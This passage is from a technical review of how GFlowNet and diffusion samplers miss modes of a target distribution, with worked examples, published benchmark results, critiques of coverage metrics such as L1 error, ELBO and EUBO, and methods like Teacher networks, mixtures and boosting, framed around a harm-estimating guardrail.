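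However, the auxiliary learns the size of the main sampler's loss only on routes that the auxiliary itself has drawn. It can move outward through a series of poorly learned states, as in the chain, but both samplers could miss a mode that no such series leads to.

Malek and colleagues tested the loss-guided method on grids where the sampler starts in one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and can stop anywhere. Rewards are high near the corners and very low elsewhere. The published errors appear to be averages per grid cell, in which case multiplying by the number of cells and halving gives the total variation distance. For on-policy training, this distance is about 0.75 on all six sizes of two-dimensional grid, from 32 × 32 to 144 × 144. A sampler that had found only one of four equal modes would have a distance of 0.75. On the 128 × 128 grid, the loss-guided method reduced the distance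 to about 0.07. An older method, whose auxiliary sampler seeks out states that look new, did equally well.

The gap between these two methods was larger when the sampler had to write strings of balanced parentheses. In 16,000 draws at length 40, on-policy training produced 89 distinct valid strings, the novelty-seeking method 102 and the loss-guided method 7,746. At length 24, however, on-policy training produced more valid strings than the loss-guided method, 15,309 against 7,770, and the paper does not explain why. The differences were small on causal graphs, which are the closest of these tasks to a guardrail's theories. With 13 variables, the loss-guided method scored 0.57 and on-policy training 0.56 on how well the predicted arrows matched the true graph, where guessing scores 0.5.

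*Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticizes exploration methods of this type because the auxiliary's reward still includes the original reward. The auxiliary may therefore keep returning to high-reward states that the main sampler has already learned well.

### Why larger batches barely help

An obvious response to a rare mode is to draw more routes at every training step. *Mixture of GFlowNets* explains why this gains so little, using the idea of a reachable set. For a policy $\pi$, a number of steps $T$ and a small probability $\epsilon$, the reachable set is

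$$\{\,x : \text{the probability that } \pi \text{ produces } x \text{ within } T \text{ steps is at least } \epsilon\,\}.$$

Every object has some chance of appearing, so the definition needs a cut-off, $\epsilon$, based on how many routes the training budget allows. A mode outside the set takes, on average, more than $1/\epsilon$ draws to find.

A larger batch draws more routes from the same policy. This lowers the smallest feasible $\epsilon$ in proportion to the extra draws, but the probability of a route falls exponentially with the number of unlikely moves on it. If the policy makes each move towards a missing mode once in 100 attempts, a mode that needs three such moves takes about a million draws, and one that needs four takes about 100 million. Running 64 machines instead of one would not make up for that hundredfold increase.

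Most of the extra routes lead to modes the sampler already reaches. They reduce noise in the training signal but hardly change which modes the sampler covers. The set of reachable modes grows when the policy changes or when routes come from a policy that behaves differently.

### The link to reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

Variational inference is an older approach to the same problem. It chooses a sampler from some family by minimizing a measure of how far the sampler is from the target. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. For a sampler $q$ and a target $p$,

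$$\text{reverse: } \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The reverse divergence weights each object by how often the sampler produces it, so an object that the sampler rarely or never produces contributes almost nothing. The forward divergence weights each object by its probability under the target, and it becomes infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to any object whose target probability is above zero.

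In the two-mode example, the reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward divergence is 6.2. If the sampler dropped the second mode, the reverse divergence would still be 0.69, but the forward divergence would be infinite. In general, a sampler that leaves out a share $m$ of the target and samples the rest in the correct proportions has a reverse divergence of $-\log(1-m)$. Leaving out the cautious theory, which has a posterior of 2%, gives a reverse divergence of 0.02. A training method that minimizes reverse divergence therefore barely penalizes the sampler for missing the one theory that should have stopped the action.

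Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, prove that on-policy trajectory balance pushes the sampler in the same direction. They consider two distributions over routes. One, $P_F$, follows the forward policy from the start. The other, $P_B$, picks an object from the true target and follows the backward policy back to the start. For the parameters $\theta$ of the forward policy,

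$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(P_F \,\|\, P_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\tau)\big].$$

The left side is the gradient of the reverse divergence, and the right side is half the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss on the sampler's own routes. On average, the two methods update the forward policy in the same way, except for a factor of two that can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. The reverse divergence between route distributions is at least as large as the one between distributions of finished objects, so reducing it to zero would still produce a correct sampler.

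The same paper's experiments on causal graphs fit the theorem. On graphs with four variables, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior (zero for a perfect match) was 0.123 for on-policy trajectory balance and 0.125 for direct minimization of the reverse KL divergence. On graphs with five variables, it was 0.277 and 0.306.

On-policy training can still find all the modes despite the equivalence, which covers only updates to the forward policy. When the backward policy is also learning, the two methods update it differently. In one experiment with a learned backward policy on a 128 × 128 grid, trajectory balance found all four modes. The reward between the modes was 0.001, ten times higher than in the grids where Malek and colleagues found on-policy training stuck at one mode.

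### What off-policy training changes

Off-policy training uses routes drawn from a source other than the current policy, such as a more random version of it or a store of old samples. Trajectory balance suits this well because, if the network can reach zero loss, the solution is the same for any source that gives every route some probability. The samples therefore don't need reweighting. Methods that minimize the reverse divergence have to reweight off-policy samples, and the weights can be so uneven that training becomes erratic.

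Whitammer and colleagues found that off-policy trajectory balance reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the five-variable graphs from 0.277 to about 0.0005, whereas off-policy minimization of the reverse divergence raised it to 0.656. In the two-mode example, sending half the training routes to the second mode would raise the average loss from 0.0002 to about 95. The failure would then be obvious, and each batch would strongly push the sampler to correct it.

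Something still has to produce a route to the missing mode. Five variables allow only about 29,000 causal graphs, so a sampler with a modest amount of randomness can visit most of them. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks, Madan and colleagues, 2023) describes the common $\epsilon$-noisy policy, which makes a random move with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the sampler. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are 20 possible moves, noise supplies any particular move 0.5% of the time. A mode that needs three moves the sampler practically never makes would then appear about once in 8 million routes, and one that needs ten such moves would appear about once in $10^{23}$.

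In 2025 experiments by Dall'Antonia and colleagues, noise barely helped a single GFlowNet learn a target made of two rings on a 31 × 31 grid. The GFlowNet learned only the inner ring, and its error was 0.0017 without noise and 0.0016 at a noise level of 0.5. In a search for antimicrobial peptides, however, a noise level of 0.1 raised the average number of distinct high-scoring peptides from 33 to about 70,000, although the results varied enormously between runs.

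Drawing finished objects uniformly at random does not work in general either. In many tasks, valid objects are hard to produce this way, and a uniform draw from the $10^{18}$ graphs on 10 variables would almost never find a good one. But if someone already knows a good object, the backward policy can generate routes to it for training. Bengio's proposal to give the sampler human-written theories could work this way.

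### Three causes of a missed mode

The chain example shows a mode that training has never visited. The sampler could represent this mode and would learn it if routes kept reaching it, so the remedy is to add a source of new routes.

A sampler can also stop visiting a mode it has already found. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so thousands of updates on common routes can undo what it learned from a few rare ones. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, describes a model that discovers a mode with a higher reward and then samples only from it.

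Storing old routes in a replay buffer and training on them again counteracts forgetting, though the buffer can't contain a mode that no route has reached. Vemgal, Lau and Precup (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer*, found that replay significantly improved mode discovery on a grid task and a molecule task compared with purely on-policy training. The improvement doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem, because replay also multiplies the effect of each route that reaches a mode by chance.

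The remaining possibility is that the mode is beyond the network's capacity. Suppose a sampler makes two yes-or-no choices, and the target gives "yes, yes" and "no, no" 49% each and the two mixed answers 1% each. If the network's second choice cannot depend on its first, it cannot match this target. It can toss a fair coin for each choice, which covers both modes but produces a mixed answer half the time, or it can always produce the same mode. The reverse divergence is 1.27 for the coin tosses and 0.71 for always answering "yes, yes", so on-policy training will favour a single mode however long it runs.

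Hu and colleagues measure this limitation with a quantity they call parameterization incompleteness, the part of the error that, to a first approximation, no small change to the network's parameters would reduce. It is zero for samplers that store a separate number for every choice, as the chain sampler does. Under the paper's assumptions, which include good coverage of the routes, training a neural network for longer lowers the expected loss towards a level set by this quantity, and only a different network can lower that level.

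A developer who knows of one missed theory can find out which cause applies by adding routes that lead to it during training. If the sampler learns the theory and keeps it after the extra routes stop, it had not visited that theory often enough before. If it learns the theory and then loses it, the cause is forgetting. If it never learns the theory, or learns it only by losing others, the network is probably too limited. This test does not show how many unknown theories the sampler has missed, or whether it missed them for the same reason.

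## Coverage measured where the right answer is known

Researchers can count missed modes exactly only when they know where all the modes are, so they test samplers on artificial targets, for which a formula gives the reward of every object. *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed tests of this kind, and its results also show that a coverage table can easily mislead.

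### The deceptive grid

Their main target is a grid with $d$ dimensions and $H$ positions along each. The sampler moves through it as it does on the grids of Malek and colleagues. It starts at the corner where every coordinate is zero, and the cell where it stops is the finished object.

The reward depends on how far each coordinate lies from the middle of its range. Let $u_i = |x_i/(H-1) - 0.5|$, which is 0 in the middle and 0.5 at either edge. Then

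$$R(x) = 0.00001 + 0.1 \times [\text{some } u_i \le 0.1] + 2 \times [\text{every } u_i \text{ is between } 0.3 \text{ and } 0.4],$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In two dimensions, the cells with a reward of 0.1 form a broad plus sign through the middle of the grid. Each quadrant contains one square block of cells with a reward of 2, and almost worthless cells surround the block. A sampler that finds the plus sign early can earn a steady reward there without ever reaching the blocks.

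This is the reward in the code that Kim and colleagues released. The formula in their paper gives the reward of 0.1 only to cells where every coordinate is near the middle. In the documentation for *gfn.gym.hypergrid*, part of the GFlowNet software library torchgfn, the developers call the paper's formula incorrect and follow the code.

Every cell with a reward of 2 counts as a mode. The largest of the four main grids has four dimensions with 32 positions along each, or about a million cells. A mode's coordinate in each dimension must be one of six positions, so there are $6^4$, or 1,296, modes, grouped in 16 blocks of 81 neighbouring cells.

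Kim and colleagues allowed each method 96,000 reward evaluations on the three smaller grids and 384,000 on the largest. They ran each method five times and reported the average number of modes found. The shares below are those averages divided by the known total number of modes in each grid.

| Training method | 128 × 128 (676 modes) | 256 × 256 (2,601 modes) | 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 (81 modes) | 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 (1,296 modes) |
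|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 28% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 1% random moves | 82% | 26% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Exploration bonus | 99.9% | 40% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Replay of high-reward cells | 100% | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Replay of poorly learned cells | 99% | 79% | 20% | 4% |
| Teacher | 100% | 94% | 63% | 19% |

All six methods use the trajectory balance loss. The Teacher is the paper's own method. The competing methods might do somewhat better with other settings, because Kim and colleagues tuned the random moves and the exploration bonus only on the smallest grid, and for a different measure of error.

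The evaluation budgets were large for grids of this size. On the three smaller grids, 96,000 evaluations are enough to evaluate every cell. On the largest, a program that picked 384,000 cells uniformly at random would find about $1 - e^{-384{,}000/1{,}048{,}576}$, or 31%, of the modes. On the smaller four-dimensional grid, 96,000 random picks would find about 77%. Both figures are higher than the Teacher's. They show that on-policy training failed here because it used its evaluations on the same few regions, not because it had too few. Random guessing is still not a good alternative, because it fails in realistic spaces.

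### How the Teacher looks for missing modes

Like the loss-guided auxiliary sampler of Malek and colleagues, the Teacher is a second GFlowNet that seeks out objects on which the main sampler, called the Student, has a high loss. To score an object $x$, the program draws a random route $\tau$ back from $x$ to the start and computes the Student's trajectory balance loss on it. The Teacher's reward is

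$$R_{\text{Teacher}}(x) = \big(\epsilon + c \times \text{loss}(\tau)\big) \times R(x)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The factor $c$ is 20 if the Student takes the route too rarely and 1 otherwise, so the Teacher concentrates on objects the Student samples too rarely. In the earlier two-mode example, the missing mode had a loss of 191. With $\alpha = 0$, the Teacher's reward would be about 3,800 for that mode and close to $\epsilon$ for the mode the Student had learned.

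On the grids, half the training routes came from the Student and half from the Teacher. Once the Student has learned an object, its loss on that object falls and the Teacher samples the object less often. If the Student became exact, the loss would be zero everywhere and the Teacher would sample in proportion to $R(x)^\alpha$.

A replay buffer that favours poorly learned cells works in nearly the same way, but only for cells already visited. The Teacher is a neural network, so it can also predict that the Student will do badly on unvisited cells that resemble those where the loss was high. On the largest grid, the buffer found 4% of the modes and the Teacher 19%.

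The results depend heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the Teacher is guided only by the Student's loss, and it found 247 modes on the largest grid. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it also favours high-reward cells, and it found 86. On a DNA design task, however, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better. Kim and colleagues also warn that in a much larger space the Teacher may itself cover only some of the regions the Student has missed.

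### An error score that is mostly counting noise

Kim and colleagues also drew 100,000 samples from each trained sampler and compared each cell's frequency with its probability under the target. They reported the average absolute difference per cell, the L1 error. On the largest grid, this error was 1.635 millionths for on-policy training, which had found 17 modes, and 1.634 millionths for the Teacher, which had found 247.

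An error of under two millionths looks small because it is an average over 1.04 million cells. Multiplying by the number of cells gives a total of about 1.70, out of a maximum of 2. Half of that is the total variation distance, about 0.85, which would mean that the sampler and the target barely overlap. Kim and colleagues do not make this conversion or the estimates that follow, which come from applying the reward in their code to the published settings.

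The distance of 0.85 is mostly an effect of the number of draws. About 592,000 cells have a reward of 0.1, and each has a target probability of about 1.6 in a million. In 100,000 draws, even an exact sampler would land on such a cell only 0.16 times on average. About 85% of these cells would therefore never appear, and any cell that did appear would have at least six times its proper share. For a cell with an expected count $\lambda$ below 1, the average absolute difference between the actual and expected counts is

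$$2\lambda e^{-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.16$, that is 1.7 times the expected count. For an exact sampler, the total over all cells is about 1.65, or an average of 1.58 millionths per cell.

A sampler that missed all 1,296 modes but sampled everything else in the right proportions would score about 1.63 millionths, only about 3% higher than a perfect sampler. Both published figures lie at the high end of that range. The L1 error therefore gives no evidence that the Teacher's final sampler had kept the modes found in training, though it doesn't prove that they were lost, because errors elsewhere on the grid also raise the score.

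The range is so narrow because the modes hold only about 4% of the probability. Their rewards add up to about 2,600, against about 59,000 for the cells with a reward of 0.1. A sampler that missed every mode could therefore have a true distance from the target of only 0.04. That could still be too much for a guardrail, because its average harm estimate can be wrong by as much as that distance.

Counting how many of the 100,000 draws landed on a mode would have been a simpler and far more sensitive test. An exact sampler would produce about 4,200 such draws, give or take roughly a hundred, so the count would show whether a sampler gave the modes roughly their proper share.

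Counting noise is a smaller problem on the 128 × 128 grid, where an exact sampler would have an apparent distance of about 0.08. Which method is better there depends on the measure. On-policy training found 95% of the modes and had a distance of about 0.18. Replaying high-reward cells found every mode but had a distance of about 0.37. Kim and colleagues suggest that replay keeps a sampler from collapsing onto a few modes but makes the target harder to fit closely.

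### ELBO and EUBO

Two other measures avoid counting cells. Both use the weight of a route,

$$w(\tau) = \frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x)}{P_F(\tau)},$$

which is the flow that should arrive by the route divided by the probability that the sampler takes it. For an exact sampler, $w$ equals the normalizing constant $Z$ on every route.

The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is the average of $\log w$ over routes that the sampler draws. The evidence upper bound, or EUBO, is the average of $\log w$ over routes traced back from draws of the true target. They differ from $\log Z$ by the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between route distributions:

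$$\text{ELBO} = \log Z - \text{reverse divergence}, \qquad \text{EUBO} = \log Z + \text{forward divergence}.$$

In the example with two equal modes, the ELBO is 0.69 nats (natural-log units) below $\log Z$ and the EUBO is 6.2 nats above it.

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposed the EUBO as a measure of coverage because it rises sharply when a sampler misses modes, while the ELBO barely changes. Other researchers had already used the EUBO as a training objective. Computing it requires samples from the target distribution, so it works only on benchmarks where those samples are available.

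Kim and colleagues used both bounds to test diffusion samplers, which are GFlowNets for continuous targets. Their sampler starts at the origin and takes 100 small random steps, and a neural network sets the average direction of each step. The final point is the sample.

One target is two-dimensional, with 25 separate peaks in a five-by-five grid. The other, Manywell, has 32 coordinates in 16 identical pairs, with two peaks in each pair. A mode of Manywell is a choice of one peak from every pair, so Manywell has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, modes. The table gives the distance of each bound from the true value of $\log Z$.

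| Training method | 25 peaks: ELBO | 25 peaks: EUBO | Manywell: ELBO | Manywell: EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1.1 below | 18.3 above | 3.6 below | 263 above |
| Replay of poorly learned points | 0.3 below | 1.8 above | 3.2 below | 46 above |
| Teacher | 0.14 below | 0.12 above | 1.2 below | 1.1 above |

On Manywell, on-policy training looks only slightly worse than the Teacher by the ELBO but far worse by the EUBO. Adding a local search that follows the slope of the target reduced the replay method's EUBO from 46 nats above the true value to about 4.

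The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the target probability each sampler covered. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that if a sampler never leaves some set of modes, the average of $w$ over its own draws equals $Z$ times the target probability of that set. A diffusion sampler can in principle reach any point, but it almost never reaches a missed mode in a few thousand draws, so the result holds approximately. Kim and colleagues report the logarithm of this average, based on 2,000 draws. For on-policy training on the 25 peaks, it was 1.008 below $\log Z$, so the sampler covered about $e^{-1.008}$, or 36%, of the target probability. That is nine peaks if all 25 are equally probable. The same calculation gives about 86% for the replay method and over 99% for the Teacher.

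On Manywell, the estimated coverage is 7% for on-policy training and 98% for the Teacher. Adding random noise to the steps gave almost exactly the same result as on-policy training, and so did replaying high-reward points. These three methods probably all settled on the heaviest of the target's 65,536 modes. The larger peak in each of the 16 pairs holds about 84.5% of the probability, so that mode holds $0.845^{16}$, or 7%.

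A sampler that covers 7% of the target perfectly has an ELBO only 2.7 nats below the true value, which is easy to overlook when the values are around 165. The EUBO's error is much harder to overlook, but it depends on how small a probability the sampler gives the missing modes as well as on how much of the target they hold, so it is not proportional to the probability missed. If a sampler gave the cautious theory from the guardrail example a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, the EUBO would be only about 0.18 nats too high. The Teacher's best result in the table is 0.12 nats too high. A sampler can therefore have an excellent EUBO and still miss a theory that should have stopped an action.

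Researchers also often report the effective sample size, which measures how equal the weights are and is 1 when every draw has the same $w$. Xu gives an example in which the target has eight modes and the sampler reproduces only one. The weights within that mode are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is about 0.99 even though 87% of the target is missing. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports the same pattern in trained networks of another type. On one target with four modes, two training methods reached only two of the modes, so coverage fell to about half, while the effective sample size stayed above 0.97.

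### Diffusion samplers since 2024

Later work confirms that on-policy diffusion samplers miss modes on hard targets. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) tested samplers that generate 32-bit strings on a target with 40 peaks in four dimensions. The standard on-policy methods did not capture all the peaks. Off-policy training with trajectory balance did at least as well as the on-policy methods on every measure, and its advantage was largest on targets with many modes.

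*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) uses larger versions of Manywell, with 64 and 128 coordinates. If the coordinates are paired as before, the larger target has $2^{64}$ modes, too many to count one by one. The paper judges samplers by the EUBO minus the ELBO, which equals the sum of the two divergences because the unknown $\log Z$ cancels. Its own method, which adds a separate searcher to supply good samples, had the smallest gap for the number of evaluations it used. A small gap is better evidence of coverage than a high ELBO, but it is computed from averages, so a sampler can miss a mode with very little probability without widening the gap much.

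High dimension is a problem even when the target has few modes. In *Improving score-based sampling via affine post-processing* (2026), the basic diffusion samplers missed most of a target's eight modes when the number of dimensions was high. Correcting the estimates that guide the sampler kept the error roughly constant from 10 to 100 dimensions, and the samples then included all eight modes, though in uneven proportions. The correction's advantage was clearest when the modes were fairly close together.

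Sampling modes in the wrong proportions is a separate failure from missing them. Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025), in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, argue that tests should check whether a sampler gives each mode the right relative weight, and should systematically vary the separation between modes and the number of dimensions. Xu trained the same diffusion architecture twice on one target, and the total shortfall in probability was nearly the same both times. In the first run, most of the shortfall was in modes the sampler never reached, and in the second, most was in modes it reached too rarely. Recomputing rewards, as a guardrail might, would correct only the second run's error.

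### What to ask of a coverage figure

The grid experiments count a mode as found if any training route ever stopped there, so the count doesn't measure how well the finished sampler covers the modes. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* counts modes the same way but also reports the total variation distance from the target. On the 128 × 128 grid, a sampler trained with plain gradient descent visited 352 of the 676 modes during training, but its final distance was 0.75 and most of its samples came from a narrow strip of the grid. On the 256 × 256 grid, after 30,000 training steps, the Teacher had visited all 2,601 modes and its distance was 0.19. A standard optimizer without a Teacher had visited fewer modes, 2,524, but was closer to the target, with a distance of 0.11.

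*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in biological sequence design. Steering training towards high-reward sequences found more modes but made the final distribution less accurate on every dataset except one. A guardrail could use theories that appeared only during training if its designers kept a list of them, but not if it relies on fresh draws.

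The definition of a mode can change a result completely. On the largest grid in the table, neighbouring cells count as separate modes, so the Teacher's 247 modes could be spread over all 16 blocks or confined to four. A guardrail missing 12 of 16 kinds of explanation is much worse than one with a few examples of each, but the mode count could be the same for both.

Kim and colleagues also tried a grid with 268 million cells. On-policy training found 229 modes, and adding 1% random moves raised this to 867, although the same noise had made little difference on smaller grids. They suggest that random moves helped because the blocks were larger, so a small detour from a known mode often ended on another. The grid has about 457,000 modes by the reward formula, so 867 is 0.2% of them.

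In their RNA design task, a mode is any sequence whose reward is in the top 0.01% and that differs from every other mode by at least one edit. There are $4^{14}$ possible sequences, so up to about 27,000 could qualify. Many of these are probably very similar, so finding another thousand may be weak evidence that the sampler has found a different kind of molecule.

Missing a mode matters more when the modes hold more of the probability. In the two-dimensional grids, they hold about 69%, so a sampler that has found only 28% of them must be seriously wrong. In the four-dimensional grids, they hold about 4%. The formula in the paper would put their share at about 95% on the largest grid. A reader who relied on that formula would conclude that on-policy training had missed nearly the whole target, when it had mostly missed a small and valuable part.

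Finally, the number of draws limits what any measure can detect. With 100,000 draws from the largest grid, even an exact sampler would miss about 50 of the 1,296 modes. Reducing the counting noise in the total variation distance to 0.05 would take about 40 million draws. The EUBO figures for the diffusion samplers are based on 2,000 draws from the target, and a mode with a probability of one in 10,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, the reported figure is the same whether or not the sampler misses that mode.

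## What more exploration and more computation buy

A developer whose sampler misses modes can use more computation to train additional samplers, search regions the sampler has explored little, or update the sampler more carefully after each batch. Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that more computation always brings improvement, and experiments with these remedies give some idea of how fast that improvement comes.

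### Sixty-four samplers on one budget

A larger batch from one policy mostly adds samples from modes the policy already reaches. *Mixture of GFlowNets* therefore trains up to 64 GFlowNets at once and pushes them into different parts of the space.

A neural network called the classifier looks at each finished object $x$ and divides it among the $K$ samplers. Sampler $k$ receives the share $f_k(x)$, the shares add up to 1, and the sampler trains on the reduced reward

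$$R_k(x) = R(x)\,f_k(x).$$

The classifier learns to predict which sampler produced an object. If one sampler happens to produce slightly more objects of some kind, the classifier assigns that sampler a larger share of that kind, which raises the sampler's reward for those objects and makes it specialize further.

A program draws from the whole group by picking sampler $k$ with probability proportional to its normalizing constant $Z_k$ and then taking a sample from it. Suppose two modes each have a reward of 1, and the classifier assigns 90% of mode A's reward and 10% of mode B's to the first sampler, and the rest to the second. Each sampler then has a $Z_k$ of 1, so the program picks them equally often. The first produces mode A 90% of the time and the second produces it 10% of the time, so the mixture gives each mode a probability of one half, which matches their equal rewards. The paper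 proves that this works for any split, provided that every sampler matches its reduced reward exactly. The mixture still misses mode B if neither sampler ever visits it.

In one variant, the samplers also exchange routes. Each sampler draws 1,024 routes per training step and sends up to 128 of them to the samplers the classifier assigns them to.

The main comparisons are with independent samplers and with data-parallel training, in which all the machines share one sampler and average their updates. With 64 machines, this amounts to training one sampler with a batch of 65,536 routes.

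All the methods had the same total budget of 262 million routes, split among their samplers. Each sampler took 128,000 training steps when there were two, but only 4,000 when there were 64. The experiment thus tests how best to use a fixed number of reward evaluations, and a method can get worse with more samplers simply because each one has trained less. The single-sampler runs stopped at half the budget, so the comparison lacks a single sampler trained on all of it.

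### How much the budget could have found

The tests used a wheat-breeding task and six reward landscapes on ten-dimensional grids. Three of the landscapes come from earlier work, including one with modes near the corners and a "sparse" one with isolated spikes. In the other three, a rule determines where the modes are. One rule concerns the parity of binary digits, another concerns prime factors, and the third has to be satisfied at a coarse scale before finer ones.

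The next table compares the budget with the sizes of five of these spaces. The mode counts for the two rule-based landscapes come from example settings in the paper, and the paper's further conditions on prime factors would lower them. The last column is calculated from the sizes.

| Task | Objects | Modes | Largest share of modes that 262 million draws could visit | Modes that uniform random draws would find |
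|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat breeding | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 100% | all |
| Corners | 10 billion | 1,024 | 100% | about 27 |
| Sparse | 1.1 trillion | 1,023 | 100% | 0.2 on average |
| Prime factors | 1.1 trillion | up to 10 billion | 2.6% | about 2 million |
| Parity | 1.1 trillion | 69 billion | 0.4% | about 16 million |

No method can visit more modes than it draws samples. On the parity landscape, even a perfect sampler would visit under 0.4% of the modes, so we can learn little about a sampler from a low percentage there.

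### Where extra samplers helped

In the wheat task, an object is a plant with 20 positions on its genome, each of which either has a beneficial gene variant or lacks it. The positions form ten pairs, and a pair is satisfied when exactly one of its two positions has the variant. Each pair can be satisfied in two ways, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 optima.

With 64 samplers, the exchange variant found 39% of the optima, while independent samplers found 31% and data-parallel training found 20%. Without the exchange, the classifier method only matched the independent samplers.

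The improvement is real, but 39% is low for a budget of about 250 draws per object in the space. The optima differ in reward because the formula penalizes variants that breeders could hardly combine, so even a correct sampler might produce some of them rarely. Still, the budget clearly included enough reward evaluations to find every optimum, since uniform guessing would have visited them all.

On the grids, the classifier method and its exchange variant generally found more modes as the number of samplers grew. Data-parallel training soon stopped improving, and independent samplers kept rediscovering the same modes. The methods differed most on the parity and coarse-to-fine landscapes. As the samplers increased from 2 to 64 there, the exchange variant's mode count stayed roughly the same, while the counts for independent and data-parallel training fell by up to a factor of ten. The methods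 ranked in the same order without a replay buffer.

The exchange slows training. With 64 samplers, a training step took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for independent samplers. The paper attributes much of the slowdown to an inefficient implementation.

### Where they did not

No method gained from more samplers on the sparse landscape. Dividing the space among samplers cannot help when they have not yet found anything in it, and a random search with the whole budget would usually find no spikes.

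One method did find every spike there, using up to eight samplers. It trains a single GFlowNet and also draws samples from mutated copies of it, adding the best objects they find to a replay buffer used to train the original. The mutated copies were nearly useless, since 1,024 draws from one of them covered only two distinct objects, so the method probably succeeded by replaying the objects with the highest rewards. It got worse quickly with more copies, because they used up the budget and left fewer steps for training the original.

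The results also depend on the loss. All the figures so far are for trajectory balance, but the researchers repeated part of the experiment with subtrajectory balance, which applies the same condition to pieces of a route. With this loss and 64 samplers on the parity landscape, all four methods finished within 7% of one another, because the ordinary methods no longer got much worse. On the corner landscape with 16 samplers, the classifier method found 100 modes, data-parallel training found 34 and independent samplers found 17. Random guessing with the full budget would find about 27.

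With detailed balance, the classifier method found slightly more modes than the other two methods on the parity landscape with 64 samplers (65 million, against 62 million and 60 million). The exchange variant found the fewest modes on that landscape at every group size. On the corner landscape with up to 16 samplers, it found 17 to 51 modes, while the other methods found 95 to 229. A developer could not assume that the best arrangement for one loss is also best for another.

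### Recombining partial samplers

Training samplers on parts of a target is useful only if their mixture reproduces the whole target. The paper checks this with four samplers on a smaller version of the corner landscape that has seven positions along each dimension and 1,024 modes. The researchers drew a million samples from each sampler. Each covered a different, sparse subset of the modes, but the weighted mixture spread its probability almost evenly over all of them. The mixture's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target was 0.00015, and the separate samplers' divergences were 50 to 75 times higher.

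The mixture's reverse divergence of 0.00015 is good evidence that it covered nearly all of the 1,024 modes. The modes held only 0.74% of the probability, so a mixture that missed all of them and got everything else right would have a divergence of just 0.0074. Missing a tenth of them would give about 0.0007, and even an exact sampler would show about 0.00013 because of counting noise in four million draws. Missing a single mode would add less than 0.00001, which is too little to detect here.

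The mixture gave the modes 0.69% of its draws instead of 0.74%. The paper attributes the difference to sampling noise, but noise in that many draws should be about a tenth as large, so the mixture probably underweights the modes by around 7%. An error of that size would rarely matter to a guardrail. The check supports the recombination formula in a case where the four samplers had together already reached every mode.

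### Training a new sampler on what is left

*Boosted GFlowNets* adds samplers one after another. Dall'Antonia and colleagues train one GFlowNet, freeze it and work out the reward $\hat R(x)$ that it already accounts for. The next sampler trains on the remainder, $R(x) - \hat R(x)$. Almost no reward remains at a mode that the frozen sampler has learned, so training does not push the new sampler to keep sampling there.

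The method has two forms, which have the same ideal solution but penalize the new sampler very differently for returning to modes the frozen sampler has learned. In the flow-additive form, the new sampler's flow plus $\hat R(x)$ should equal $R(x)$. In the target-residual form, the new flow should equal the remainder, $R(x) - \hat R(x)$. Suppose the frozen sampler has fully learned a mode with a reward of 1, and the new one still sends a flow of 0.5 to it. The flow-additive loss is $(\log 1.5)^2$, or about 0.16. The target-residual loss compares 0.5 with a remainder of almost zero. If the program sets that remainder to one ten-millionth to avoid dividing by zero, the loss is about 238, which pushes the new sampler away from the mode much more strongly.

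Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that adding a new sampler does no harm if the earlier ones are already exactly right, because its optimal weight is then zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the new sampler will reach a missed mode, which still requires a route to it.

Their synthetic tests used a 31 × 31 grid on which the sampler takes 30 steps from the centre. Distances are total variation distances, converted from what appear to be per-cell averages. On the two-ring target, a single GFlowNet had a distance of about 0.82 after 10,000 epochs. Stopping it at 3,000 epochs and giving the other 7,000 to a second sampler reduced this to about 0.12. On a target shaped like two crescents, the distance fell from 0.48 to 0.09.

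Boosting achieved less on eight separate peaks, where three samplers reduced the distance from about 0.87 to 0.62. A single sampler with random moves reached about 0.48 at the best noise level, and adding boosting improved on that only marginally. The ring result was also less reliable with more noise. At a noise level of 0.2, the spread between runs was nearly as large as the average error, so the second sampler evidently failed in some runs.

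In the search for antimicrobial peptides, the target-residual form with two samplers raised the average number of distinct high-scoring peptides from 33 to 2,672 without noise, and from about 5,000 to 60,000 at a noise level of 0.3. The average of 2,672 has a standard deviation of 5,870 over five runs, so one or two runs must account for most of it. At a noise level of 0.3, the flow-additive form found only 163 peptides, far fewer than a single GFlowNet. The paper says that boosting found substantially more peptides in every condition, but its table supports this only for the target-residual form.

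Boosting also becomes slower as it goes on, because training each new sampler requires an estimate from every earlier one.

### Steering the search away from known regions

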